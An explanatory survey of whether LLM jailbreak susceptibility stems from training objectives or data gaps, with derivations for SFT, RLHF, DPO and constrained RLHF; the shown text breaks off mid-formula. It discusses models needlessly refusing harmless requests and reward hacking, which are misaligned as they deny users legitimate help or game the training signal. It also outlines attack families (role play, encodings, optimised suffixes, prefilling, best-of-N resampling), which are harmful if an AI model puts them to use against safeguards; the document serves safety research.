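# Is Jailbreak Susceptibility a Property of the Training Objective or of the Data?

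## What jailbreaks are and how models learn to refuse

A jailbreak is a prompt, or other text in a language model's context, that makes a safety-trained model give help it would otherwise refuse. The companies behind chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude train them to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud, harassment and the like. Users have shared ways around those refusals since ChatGPT came out in 2022, and new jailbreaks still appear as developers patch their models.

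Researchers disagree about why jailbreaks work. Some blame the training objective, the quantity that training minimises or maximises. Others blame the training data, which leave out many of the inputs a model can handle. A third explanation is that the weakness comes from the base model, the network after it has learned from general text but before developers train it to refuse. The answer matters to developers because improving either the objective or the data will not fix a flaw in the other.

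*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines an attack as submitting an altered version of a request that the model refuses. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to the original request. This working definition excludes tampering with the model itself, for instance by deleting the "refusal direction" in its internal activations.

### Attack types and success rates

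Role-play attacks wrap the request in a fictional scene or give the model a character without rules. Encoding and translation attacks rewrite it in a cipher, an odd character format or a language that safety training rarely covers. Optimised-suffix attacks add a string after the request to make a harmful answer more probable. An algorithm searches for this string, often using the model's gradients. *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes these families, along with attacks that fill the context with many examples of harmful requests and compliant answers.

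In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The attack exploits shallow alignment, the tendency of safety training to change mainly the first few tokens of an answer. *Prefill-level Jailbreak* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) studied it on open-weight models. The attacker needs access to the part of the context that holds the answer, which anyone who runs an open-weight model has. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that vendors of closed models usually block this access.

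Random resampling repeatedly sends a request, or randomly altered versions of it, until the model gives a harmful answer. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes and colleagues (2024) took altered text prompts that had worked once and sent each of them 100 more times at the ordinary level of randomness. The prompts worked again only 30% of the time on average, so most of the original successes came from chance rather than from prompts that work reliably.

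The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\big]$$

$n$ is the number of requests, $q_i$ is the $i$-th request, $y_{it}$ is the model's answer to $q_i$ on attempt $t$, and $K$ is the number of attempts allowed. $J$ is the judge, a person or program that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

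Both $J$ and $K$ can greatly change the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 requests each. Translation attacks scored 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 selected answers had just translated the request back into English.

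The same team then asked Llama 2 7B each unaltered request 100 times. The model had answered none of them harmfully on a single try, but over 100 tries the stricter judge counted at least one success for half of the requests. Some of those may be judging errors, since the judge had 100 chances to be wrong on each request. One-try figures are still misleading, because a 1% chance of success per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 independent attempts.

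Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that make sense to compare and the judges measure those quantities accurately. The first condition rules out comparing a one-try rate with a best-of-many rate.

### Training, stage by stage

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, most of it from the internet. The resulting base model can continue a burglar's memoir as well as it can a chemistry lecture, and nothing in pretraining teaches it to refuse.

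The recipe for the next stages became standard with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built it from GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A mild test request from Wei and colleagues can illustrate what each stage rewards. A user asks which tools would cut down a stop sign, and the model might refuse or list tools.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. People write good answers to a set of prompts, about 13,000 of them for InstructGPT, and the model learns to imitate those answers. The loss, which *OpenRLHF* (2024) spells out in slightly different symbols, is

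$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for the prompt, $y_i$ for the $i$-th token of the written answer and $y_{<i}$ for the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to that token. If the written answer to the stop-sign request is a refusal, the loss falls as each word of that refusal becomes more likely. A first token at probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and at 0.9 it adds 0.11. No term mentions the list of tools, which becomes less likely only because probabilities must sum to one. The loss also scores every token with the earlier words of the refusal already in place, so it never covers an answer that has started to comply.

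Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a judgement of better and worse. Labellers compare several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, learns to give the preferred answer $y_w$ a higher score than the rejected answer $y_l$. The language model then trains to score well. Ouyang and colleagues maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

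and the loss is this quantity with its sign reversed. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, in the first part over prompts $x$ and answers $y$ that the model itself produces. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the model as SFT left it. Averaged over the model's own answers, the logarithm of the ratio is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The last part rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text $z$, with weight $\gamma$.

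A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, so a language model optimized against it without constraint drifts into text that scores well but reads badly. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes the KL term as a guard against this reward hacking. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps both the KL term and the pretraining term, but it computes the pretraining term on the SFT examples because the original pretraining text was unavailable.

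On the stop-sign request, RLHF rewards refusal if the reward model scores refusal higher. How much the KL term holds this back depends on $\beta$. With $\gamma$ at zero, the best possible model has a known form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, restate. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, it fixes the odds between them:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\; e^{\,[r_\phi(x,a)-r_\phi(x,b)]/\beta}$$

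Here $\pi^*$ is the best possible model, and each extra point of reward multiplies the reference model's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model refuses four times in five and lists tools otherwise, and refusal scores one point higher. At $\beta = 1$, the odds of refusal rise from 4 to 1 to about 11 to 1, so the model still lists tools roughly one time in twelve. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a working setting of $\beta = 0.05$, at which the same point multiplies the odds by about 485 million. The KL term still keeps the probability of listing tools above zero, but at that strength it does little to preserve a harmful answer that the reward model scores correctly, even allowing that reward scales vary and that real training may stop short of the optimum.

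Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model and trains on the labelled pairs directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

$\Delta_w$ is the logarithm of the preferred answer's probability under the trained model, minus the same logarithm under the reference model. $\Delta_l$ is the matching difference for the rejected answer. The average is over the labelled pairs, and the function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the reference model keeps the KL constraint in force, although the loss has no explicit KL term. With the refusal as $y_w$ and the list of tools as $y_l$, the loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of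 the list, the loss drops to 0.63 at $\beta = 0.1$. Because the loss depends on the gap between $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$, it can fall even while the refusal becomes less likely, provided the list of tools loses probability faster.

### Where the objective ends and the data begin

With the formulas in view, the disputed line is fairly easy to draw.

| Stage | Objective | Data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Log loss on each token, with equal weights | Prompts and written answers |
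| RLHF | Reward maximisation, the KL term and $\beta$, the pretraining term and $\gamma$ | Prompts, compared answers, preference labels |
| DPO | Log loss on the gap within each pair, $\beta$, the tie to the reference model | Prompts, answer pairs, preference labels |

A developer can change the objective by raising $\beta$ or giving the first tokens more weight, or change only the data by adding encoded requests with refusals as answers.

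The reward model belongs to both the objective and the data, because it is part of the RLHF formula but learns how to score answers from labels. If it gives a high score to a harmful answer in an unfamiliar cipher, the formula has still been applied as written, and the fault is that the labellers never saw such examples.

InstructGPT is a harder case. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks for something harmful. They prioritised helpfulness during training and asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The model learned to prioritise helpfulness from demonstrations and preference labels, so that priority belongs to the data, even though the resulting model had conflicting aims. Conflicting aims therefore don't prove that the training objective is wrong.

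### How the question took shape in 2023

Wei and colleagues proposed two failure modes that most later discussion starts from. The first is competing objectives, in which helpfulness, instruction-following or the habits of pretraining override the aim of refusing. An attack can ask for something harmless in itself, such as a particular opening phrase, after which a refusal would be very unusual text. The second is mismatched generalisation, in which a model has abilities that its safety training does not cover. A large model learns common text encodings during pretraining and can follow instructions written in them, but its safety training probably contained few or no such requests.

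They tested 30 methods, including a control with no attack, on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and labelled the answers by hand. The main set held 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. Without an attack, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Claude v1.3 with none. The best single attack worked on 94% of them for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude v1.3. For each model, every request succeeded with at least one attack. On another 317 requests, which they had not seen while designing the attacks, at least one of the top three attacks worked 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude v1.3.

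Tests of small variations of the attacks gave some support to the proposed mechanisms. Telling GPT-4 to begin its answer agreeably worked on 22% of requests, compared with 6% when it was told to begin with a neutral greeting. Rules that forbade the usual language of refusal worked on 25% of requests, and the reverse of those rules worked on none.

There were signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role play. Of four role-play prompts from a public sharing site, three failed completely on Claude v1.3 and the fourth worked on 9% of requests, whereas the best of them worked on 75% with GPT-4. But training data aimed at role play did not protect the model against other kinds of attack, and an encoding attack still worked on 38% of requests.

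The paper therefore argued that scaling up would not solve the problem. For competing objectives, it named the root cause as "likely the optimization objective rather than the dataset or model size", and it pointed to the KL and pretraining terms in InstructGPT's formula. On this argument, a model that must stay close to its pretrained version while learning to refuse will sometimes stay close when it should refuse. For mismatched generalisation, the paper argued that models gain abilities with scale, and safety training has to cover each new one. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from encoded requests only because it mostly failed to interpret them, while GPT-4 could interpret them and complied with about a third.

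These results are dated and indirect. Wei and colleagues noted that they had no access to either company's training data or training code, so they never changed an objective or a dataset to measure the effect. Their strongest attacks also combined both failure modes in one prompt. The tests show that the two ideas are good guides for building attacks, but not that either one is the cause of jailbreak susceptibility.

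Peláez-González and colleagues later added a third failure, lack of robustness, in which the safety data cover a harmful request but contain too few examples for the model's refusal to withstand small disturbances. This is also a claim about the data, specifically their quantity.

### Susceptibility in 2026

The broadest recent measurement of jailbreaks on open-weight models comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that builds AI benchmarks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 264 harmful requests, first as written and then reworked by known single-prompt attacks. The attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. Role play and templates were the most effective, producing unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks stayed below 15%. Unsafe answers increased most for the kinds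 of requests that models had refused most reliably without an attack. For violent crimes, the unsafe share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%.

Three models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations but cannot yet tell which is right. The models may have failed to understand the reworked prompts, or the automated judge may have failed to decode the answers. The models may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Claude v1.3 showed similar behavior in 2023, when it refused even a harmless control question placed inside a role-play prompt.

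The absolute rates are uncertain because the judge's error rate on the full benchmark is unknown. On a sample labelled by humans, the judge marked 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. If those error rates held across the benchmark, the judge would have marked at least 37.9% of all answers as unsafe, far more than either headline figure. The labelled sample was evidently harder to judge than the benchmark as a whole.

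In version 0.5, from October 2025, safe answers fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, from 79.89% to 60.07%. The corresponding drop is now 7.57 points, but this doesn't establish progress. Goel and colleagues tested 39 models on 1,200 requests, with a different set of attacks and a different judge, and none of their models was safer under attack. By the standard of Chouldechova and colleagues, the two figures estimate different things.

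The mix of models alone could account for much of the change. In version 1.0, the three small models lost about 21 points on average, close to the old result. Since the average loss over all eight models is 7.57 points, the five larger models must have lost roughly nothing on average.

That seems to count against the claim that scale does not help, but eight models from different makers are too few to settle the question. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that, across a wider set of models, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies also reported that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested, though the expert effort needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Davies credits this increase to engineering work on safeguards.

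Closed models, which the MLCommons benchmark leaves out, vary even more. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) estimated what an attacker would spend to find one method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5. The testers found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost above $14,000. These estimates apply to whole products, which may include filters and monitors as well as the model, so they do not measure how much of the difference comes from trained refusal.

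## The case that the training objective is at fault

Critics of the training objective argue that perfect data would not prevent jailbreaks. Even if labellers compared every pair of answers correctly and the reward model always scored a refusal above a harmful answer, the critics say, an attacker could still jailbreak the model that best satisfies the usual objectives.

### What the KL term preserves

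The argument rests on the odds formula given earlier for RLHF without the pretraining term, which takes only a few steps to derive. For one prompt $x$, the goal is the distribution $\pi$ over answers $y$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward. To find the maximum, define a new distribution

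$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

in which $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. With this in place of $r$, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

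The first part does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes $\pi^*$ as the reference model tilted towards answers with high reward. The tilt multiplies each reference probability by a positive number, so any answer the reference model can give keeps a nonzero probability, however badly it scores.

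Suppose a request has two possible answers, a refusal and a harmful one, and the refusal earns a reward 5 points higher. At $\beta = 1$, the tilt divides the odds of the harmful answer by $e^5$, or about 148. If the reference model complies 30% of the time, the trained model complies about 0.3% of the time. If an attacker rewords the request so that the reference model would comply 99% of the time, the trained model complies about 40% of the time, even though the reward gap is still 5.

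| Compliance of the reference model | Trained model, $\beta = 1$ | Trained model, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (plain request) | 0.3% | 0.002% |
| 99% (attacked request) | 40% | 0.5% |

Halving $\beta$ squares the divisor, to about 22,000, and lowers an attack's chance of success to about 0.5% per attempt. An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would still have more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

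Attacks based on competing objectives fit this picture well. When a prompt demands a particular opening phrase, the reference model becomes very unlikely to produce a refusal, so the reward for refusing must outweigh a larger KL penalty. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) wrote of the KL term that "this regularization is exactly the problem". They also proved a lower bound on the attacker's chance of success for jailbreaks in general. Their theorem treats a prompt as a harmful concept plus a wording, and lets the attacker change only the wording, which can shift the model's distribution over answers by a limited amount. The bound is higher when the attacker can shift the distribution further and when the possible harmful answers outnumber the safe ones by more.

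The theorem is weaker evidence against the training objective than it seems, because it assumes that safety training leaves harmful answers possible. A model that computes its probabilities with a softmax function, as most do, gives every answer a probability above zero, with or without a KL term. The risk depends on how small the probability of a harmful answer is, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that training can push it close to zero. They also tie the size of the safe set to the size of the preference dataset, so their argument is partly about data. Their remedy, E-RLHF, keeps the KL term but computes it against the reference model's answers to a safer version of the prompt.

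The 40% in the example also depends on training having reached the optimum on the attacked prompt. RLHF averages its objective over the prompts in the training set. On any other prompt, the model's behaviour depends on how the network generalises, and the formula need not hold. Those who blame the data argue that if the attacked prompt was never in training, its absence may be enough to explain the failure.

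The result also depends on $\beta$. If the reference model complies 99% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.05, the working setting mentioned earlier, the reward gap would have to shrink from 5 to 0.25 for the trained model to comply 40% of the time. A reward model that scores refusals and harmful answers almost equally on attacked prompts most likely lacked such prompts in its training data. The KL term alone therefore explains jailbreaks only where it is strong relative to the reward gap.

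Developers cannot simply drop the KL term. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared training with and without it. With an ordinary reward model, dropping the term made results much worse because of reward hacking, but dropping it improved results when the reward model was built to score unfamiliar answers low.

### Where DPO stops pushing

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it aims at the same optimum. *Suan* (2026) describes how its loss comes from inserting the KL optimum into a standard model of how people choose between two answers. How DPO approaches that optimum is a separate problem. Write $m = \Delta_w - \Delta_l$ for the amount by which the refusal has gained on the harmful answer since training began, measured in log-probability. Each step then moves the parameters in the direction

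$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ scales the step. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks roughly like $e^{-\beta m}$ as the refusal's margin $m$ grows. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that the factor shrinks regardless of the refusal's absolute probability.

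For a harmful answer of 100 tokens and $\beta = 0.1$, cutting each token's probability by 40% raises $m$ to about 51 even if the refusal's probability is unchanged. The factor then falls to about 0.006, just over 1% of its starting value, so a refusal that began at 60% probability could stay near 60% for the rest of training. Ordinary log loss on the refusal would keep raising that probability until the refusal was nearly certain. Zhao and colleagues therefore split the loss into log loss on the refusal and a separate penalty on the harmful answer, and the resulting models resisted jailbreaks better in their tests.

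Other researchers have worried that DPO widens the gap between the two answers too far. *Suan* describes a variant called identity preference optimisation, which limits the gap because DPO can keep widening it and overfit the training pairs. The two complaints are compatible, because the gap can grow very wide when the probability of one harmful answer collapses, even if the refusal barely becomes more likely.

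Zhao and colleagues also complain that the loss does not directly penalise answers outside the pairs. In the stop-sign example, the pair contains a refusal and a list of tools, so the loss has no term for a short story in which a character names the tools. If the changes that favour the refusal also make the story more likely, nothing in the loss counteracts this. RLHF is less exposed to this problem because it samples new answers from the model and scores them all with the reward model. Covering more kinds of harmful answer in the pairs would help DPO, but nobody can write down every harmful answer in advance.

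### How a harmful answer can become more likely

Even the harmful answer in the pair is not certain to lose probability. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, traced this to a property they call gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the refusal's log-probability, meaning the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and let $g_l$ be the same for the harmful answer. After one small DPO step, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

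$$\begin{aligned}\delta_w &\approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\right)\\ \delta_l &\approx C\left(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\right)\end{aligned}$$

where $C$ is a positive number that combines the step size, $\beta$ and the fading factor. The gap grows by $\delta_w - \delta_l = C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the loss improves as intended. But the inner product $g_w\cdot g_l$ appears in both lines. If it is larger than $\|g_l\|^2$, the harmful answer gains probability.

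For instance, let $\|g_w\|^2 = 9$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 4$ and $g_w\cdot g_l = 5$. The refusal's log-probability rises by $4C$ and the harmful answer's by $C$. The gap widens by $3C$, but the model is also more likely than before to give the harmful answer. If the two squared lengths are swapped, the refusal's log-probability falls by $C$ and the harmful answer's by $4C$.

The inner product tends to be large when the two answers share many words. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of short statements. The correct answer became more likely when each answer was a single word, "positive" or "negative", but less likely when the same words followed both labels. The decline was steeper when this shared continuation was longer. On a summarisation dataset, DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected summaries. Yuan and colleagues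 found that both probabilities commonly fall together because the rejected answer often has the larger gradient. None of these experiments used harmful requests, so they establish the mechanism but not how often it weakens safety training.

Changing the loss to fix one fault can introduce another. Several variants of DPO add log loss on the preferred answer, which makes that answer's probability more likely to rise but, by the same algebra, makes it harder for the rejected answer's probability to fall. Yuan and colleagues suggest weighting the two answers in inverse proportion to the lengths of their gradients. In the first example above, this would raise the probability of the refusal and lower that of the harmful answer.

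When both answers in a pair lose probability, some other answer must gain it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". They then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from refusals to compliance, although every training pair was meant to make the model safer.

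This is the most striking evidence against the margin-based objective, but in this case a change to the data worked better than a change to the objective. Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in refusals by removing the pairs whose two answers were most similar in the model's internal representations. Adding log loss on the preferred answer was less effective.

### A fixed weight or a constraint

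Standard RLHF and DPO fold helpfulness and safety into one preference. A developer can instead train a second model to give each answer a cost for harm, $c$, and subtract a multiple of it from the reward. With a fixed weight $\nu$, the score is $r - \nu c$, and the developer has to guess $\nu$. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set a limit on the average cost instead:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d$$

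They enforced the limit $d$ with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight $\lambda$ that changes during training. While the average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm counts for more in the next update. When the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

The team compared this method with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, served one aim at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as the adjustable weight.

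*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) showed, however, that for any given $\lambda$, the KL optimum under a constraint has the same form as before, with $r - \lambda c$ in place of the reward. Suppose a harmful answer is 2 points more helpful than a refusal and 1 point more costly. At $\lambda = 7$ the refusal scores 5 points higher, and the percentages in the table above apply again. Once training settles on a value of $\lambda$, that value is a fixed weight, and a developer who guessed it in advance would have had the same optimum. The advantage that Dai and colleagues measured probably came from the path training took, or from a weight they had not tried.

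Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful answers on the paper's evaluation set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The objective doesn't account for all of this drop, because the training data also improved. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model and added the successful prompts to the training set. Labelling harm and helpfulness separately also made the labels more consistent. Labellers agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when they gave one overall preference.

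*Certifiable Safe RLHF* went back to a fixed weight. Its objective subtracts $\lambda\max(\mathbb{E}[c]-d,\,0)$ from the average reward, so the penalty disappears once the average cost is within the limit. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, a weight of at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the best model within $\epsilon$ of the limit. For rewards up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, a weight of 100 is enough. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, the method gave 14 unsafe answers, against 98 for Safe RLHF. But besides using a different penalty, the new model learned from a cost model trained on hand-labelled jailbreak answers, and the same cost model scored the test.

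The two approaches are closely related. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an adjustable multiplier but caps it. The most severe choice of multiplier is the cap when the average cost is over the limit and zero when it is under. This choice gives exactly the fixed penalty of *Certifiable Safe RLHF*.

Some methods impose the constraint by changing the data. *BSO* (2026) describes one, SafeDPO, that swaps the labels on pairs in which labellers preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. Another relabels every pair according to $r - \lambda c$ and then trains as usual. A developer can therefore make the same correction in the objective or in the labels, so a successful result does not show which was originally at fault.

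### Average harm and rare failures

All these constraints limit an average. Dai and colleagues started with a stricter rule, that every answer to every prompt must be harmless, but reinforcement learning could not easily enforce it, so they limited the average instead. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, illustrate how this permits unsafe answers. If any cost above zero counts as unsafe and a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5. The model meets a limit of zero because the very safe first answer offsets the unsafe second one.

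Their remedy counts only the positive part of each cost, so the average in this example becomes 2.5 and shows the violation. They tried both rules on a model that already met the average limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit made the model no safer, but training under the new rule reduced the number of unsafe answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the limit on average harmfulness to hold with high probability, not just in the training sample. This protects a developer against an unlucky sample, but it does not remove the problem, because the guarantee still concerns the average.

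*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, a version of RLHF that maximises the average reward among the worst fraction of sampled answers. This average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). If 98 of 100 answers score 1 and the other two score −9, the overall average is 0.8, but the average of the worst five is −3.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, using the same reward and cost models for each method. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave 55% safe answers, Safe RLHF gave 93%, and a constraint that gave more weight to the answers with the highest cost scores gave 97%. The cost model used in training also judged these answers, which inflates the results for every method trained on it. On HarmBench, an outside set of harmful prompts, a separate judge found the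 model trained with the weighted constraint less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. Results varied by several points between training runs, so a difference this small is weak evidence that the weighting helped.

Since the reward and cost models stayed the same, this is some of the better evidence that the objective matters by itself. The gain was small, however, and the method still looks for the worst answers to prompts in the training set. An attacker looks for the worst prompt. If one training prompt in 10,000 carries a certain attack, and the model's loss is 10 on each of them, they add only 0.001 to the average loss. The attacker can send that kind of prompt every time. An objective that matched the threat would be

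$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a\in A}\ \ell\big(\theta, a(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $A$ is a set of attacks, $a(x)$ is the request after attack $a$, and $\ell$ is the loss. Adversarial training approximates this. The maximum is a choice of objective, but someone still has to decide which attacks go into $A$, and that choice is much like deciding what data to collect.

### Weights on single tokens

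The objectives above score whole answers, although a refusal often turns on a few words such as "sorry" or "however". The uneven effect of training on early and later tokens makes this a serious matter for safety. In one version of their method, Zhao and colleagues multiply the loss on each token of the refusal by

$$w_t = \left(\frac{p_t}{q_t}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that a safer model, one that already refuses well, gives to the token, $q_t$ is the reference model's probability for it, and $\tau$ controls how much the weights vary. At $\tau = 1$, a token to which the safer model gives probability 0.9 and the reference model 0.3 counts three times as much as a token to which both give the same probability. In practice the safer model can be one trained with DPO, so the weights depend on the preference pairs used to train it. If the model did not learn a phrase from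 those pairs, that phrase may get little extra weight.

*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) focuses on the rejected answer instead. The method identifies tokens to which the trained model assigns a much higher probability than the reference model does, compared with the rest of the same answer, and adds a penalty for them that grows during training. A safety classifier, Llama Guard, rated 86.8% of the resulting model's answers as safe. The evaluation used ordinary safety datasets, so it does not establish whether the model resists jailbreaks.

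Neither a Lagrange multiplier nor token weights add attacked prompts to the training set. The multiplier adjusts how much harm counts against helpfulness across all the data, and the weights adjust how much the model learns from each part of an answer.

### The cost in needless refusals

If a model still gives harmful answers because the penalty for them is too weak, a developer could raise the penalty. The usual reply is that the model will then refuse harmless requests, and a model that refuses everything satisfies any limit on harm.

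The same algebra shows how this happens. Suppose a novelist asks how a character might pick a lock, and a good answer is 3 points more helpful than a refusal, but the cost model wrongly adds 0.8 to the cost because of the word "lock". With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that answers 95% of the time, the trained model answers about 97% of the time at $\lambda = 3$ but only about 59% at $\lambda = 7$. Yet at the lower weight, the harmful answer from the earlier example would have a probability of about 14%, instead of 0.3% at the higher weight. With an accurate cost model, the higher weight would do no damage here, because there would be no false cost to multiply.

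Such errors can be very common. For *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, human experts checked Safe RLHF's answers to 1,000 prompts and confirmed that at least 714 were safe. Safe RLHF's own cost model rated only 94 as safe, so it must have flagged more than 600 harmless answers. The team behind the comparison had a competing method and used its own test prompts, but the gap is too wide to be explained by differing judgments of what is safe.

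Recent results do not show a fixed trade-off between safety and helpfulness. In the experiments of Chittepu and colleagues, the constraint that produced 97% safe answers was somewhat less helpful than Safe RLHF. Three gentler ways of weighting the tail produced about 96% safe answers and matched Safe RLHF on helpfulness. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* tests its model on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. By human judgement, the model correctly answered 225 harmless prompts and refused 191 harmful ones, while Safe RLHF answered 221 and refused 179. The stronger penalty came with slightly fewer needless refusals, probably because the new cost model was less sensitive to alarming words.

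## The case that gaps in the training data are at fault

Those who blame gaps in the training data argue that a better objective cannot make up for missing examples. The loss is computed only on examples in the training set, and an attacker can look for inputs that those examples do not cover.

A rough formula shows how refusal spreads from those cases to other inputs. Suppose SFT teaches a model to give the same refusal $r$ to $n$ harmful requests $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the log-probability of that refusal after request $x$. One small step of size $\eta$ changes the log-probability of refusing a new request $x'$ by approximately

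$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x')\cdot g(x_i)$$

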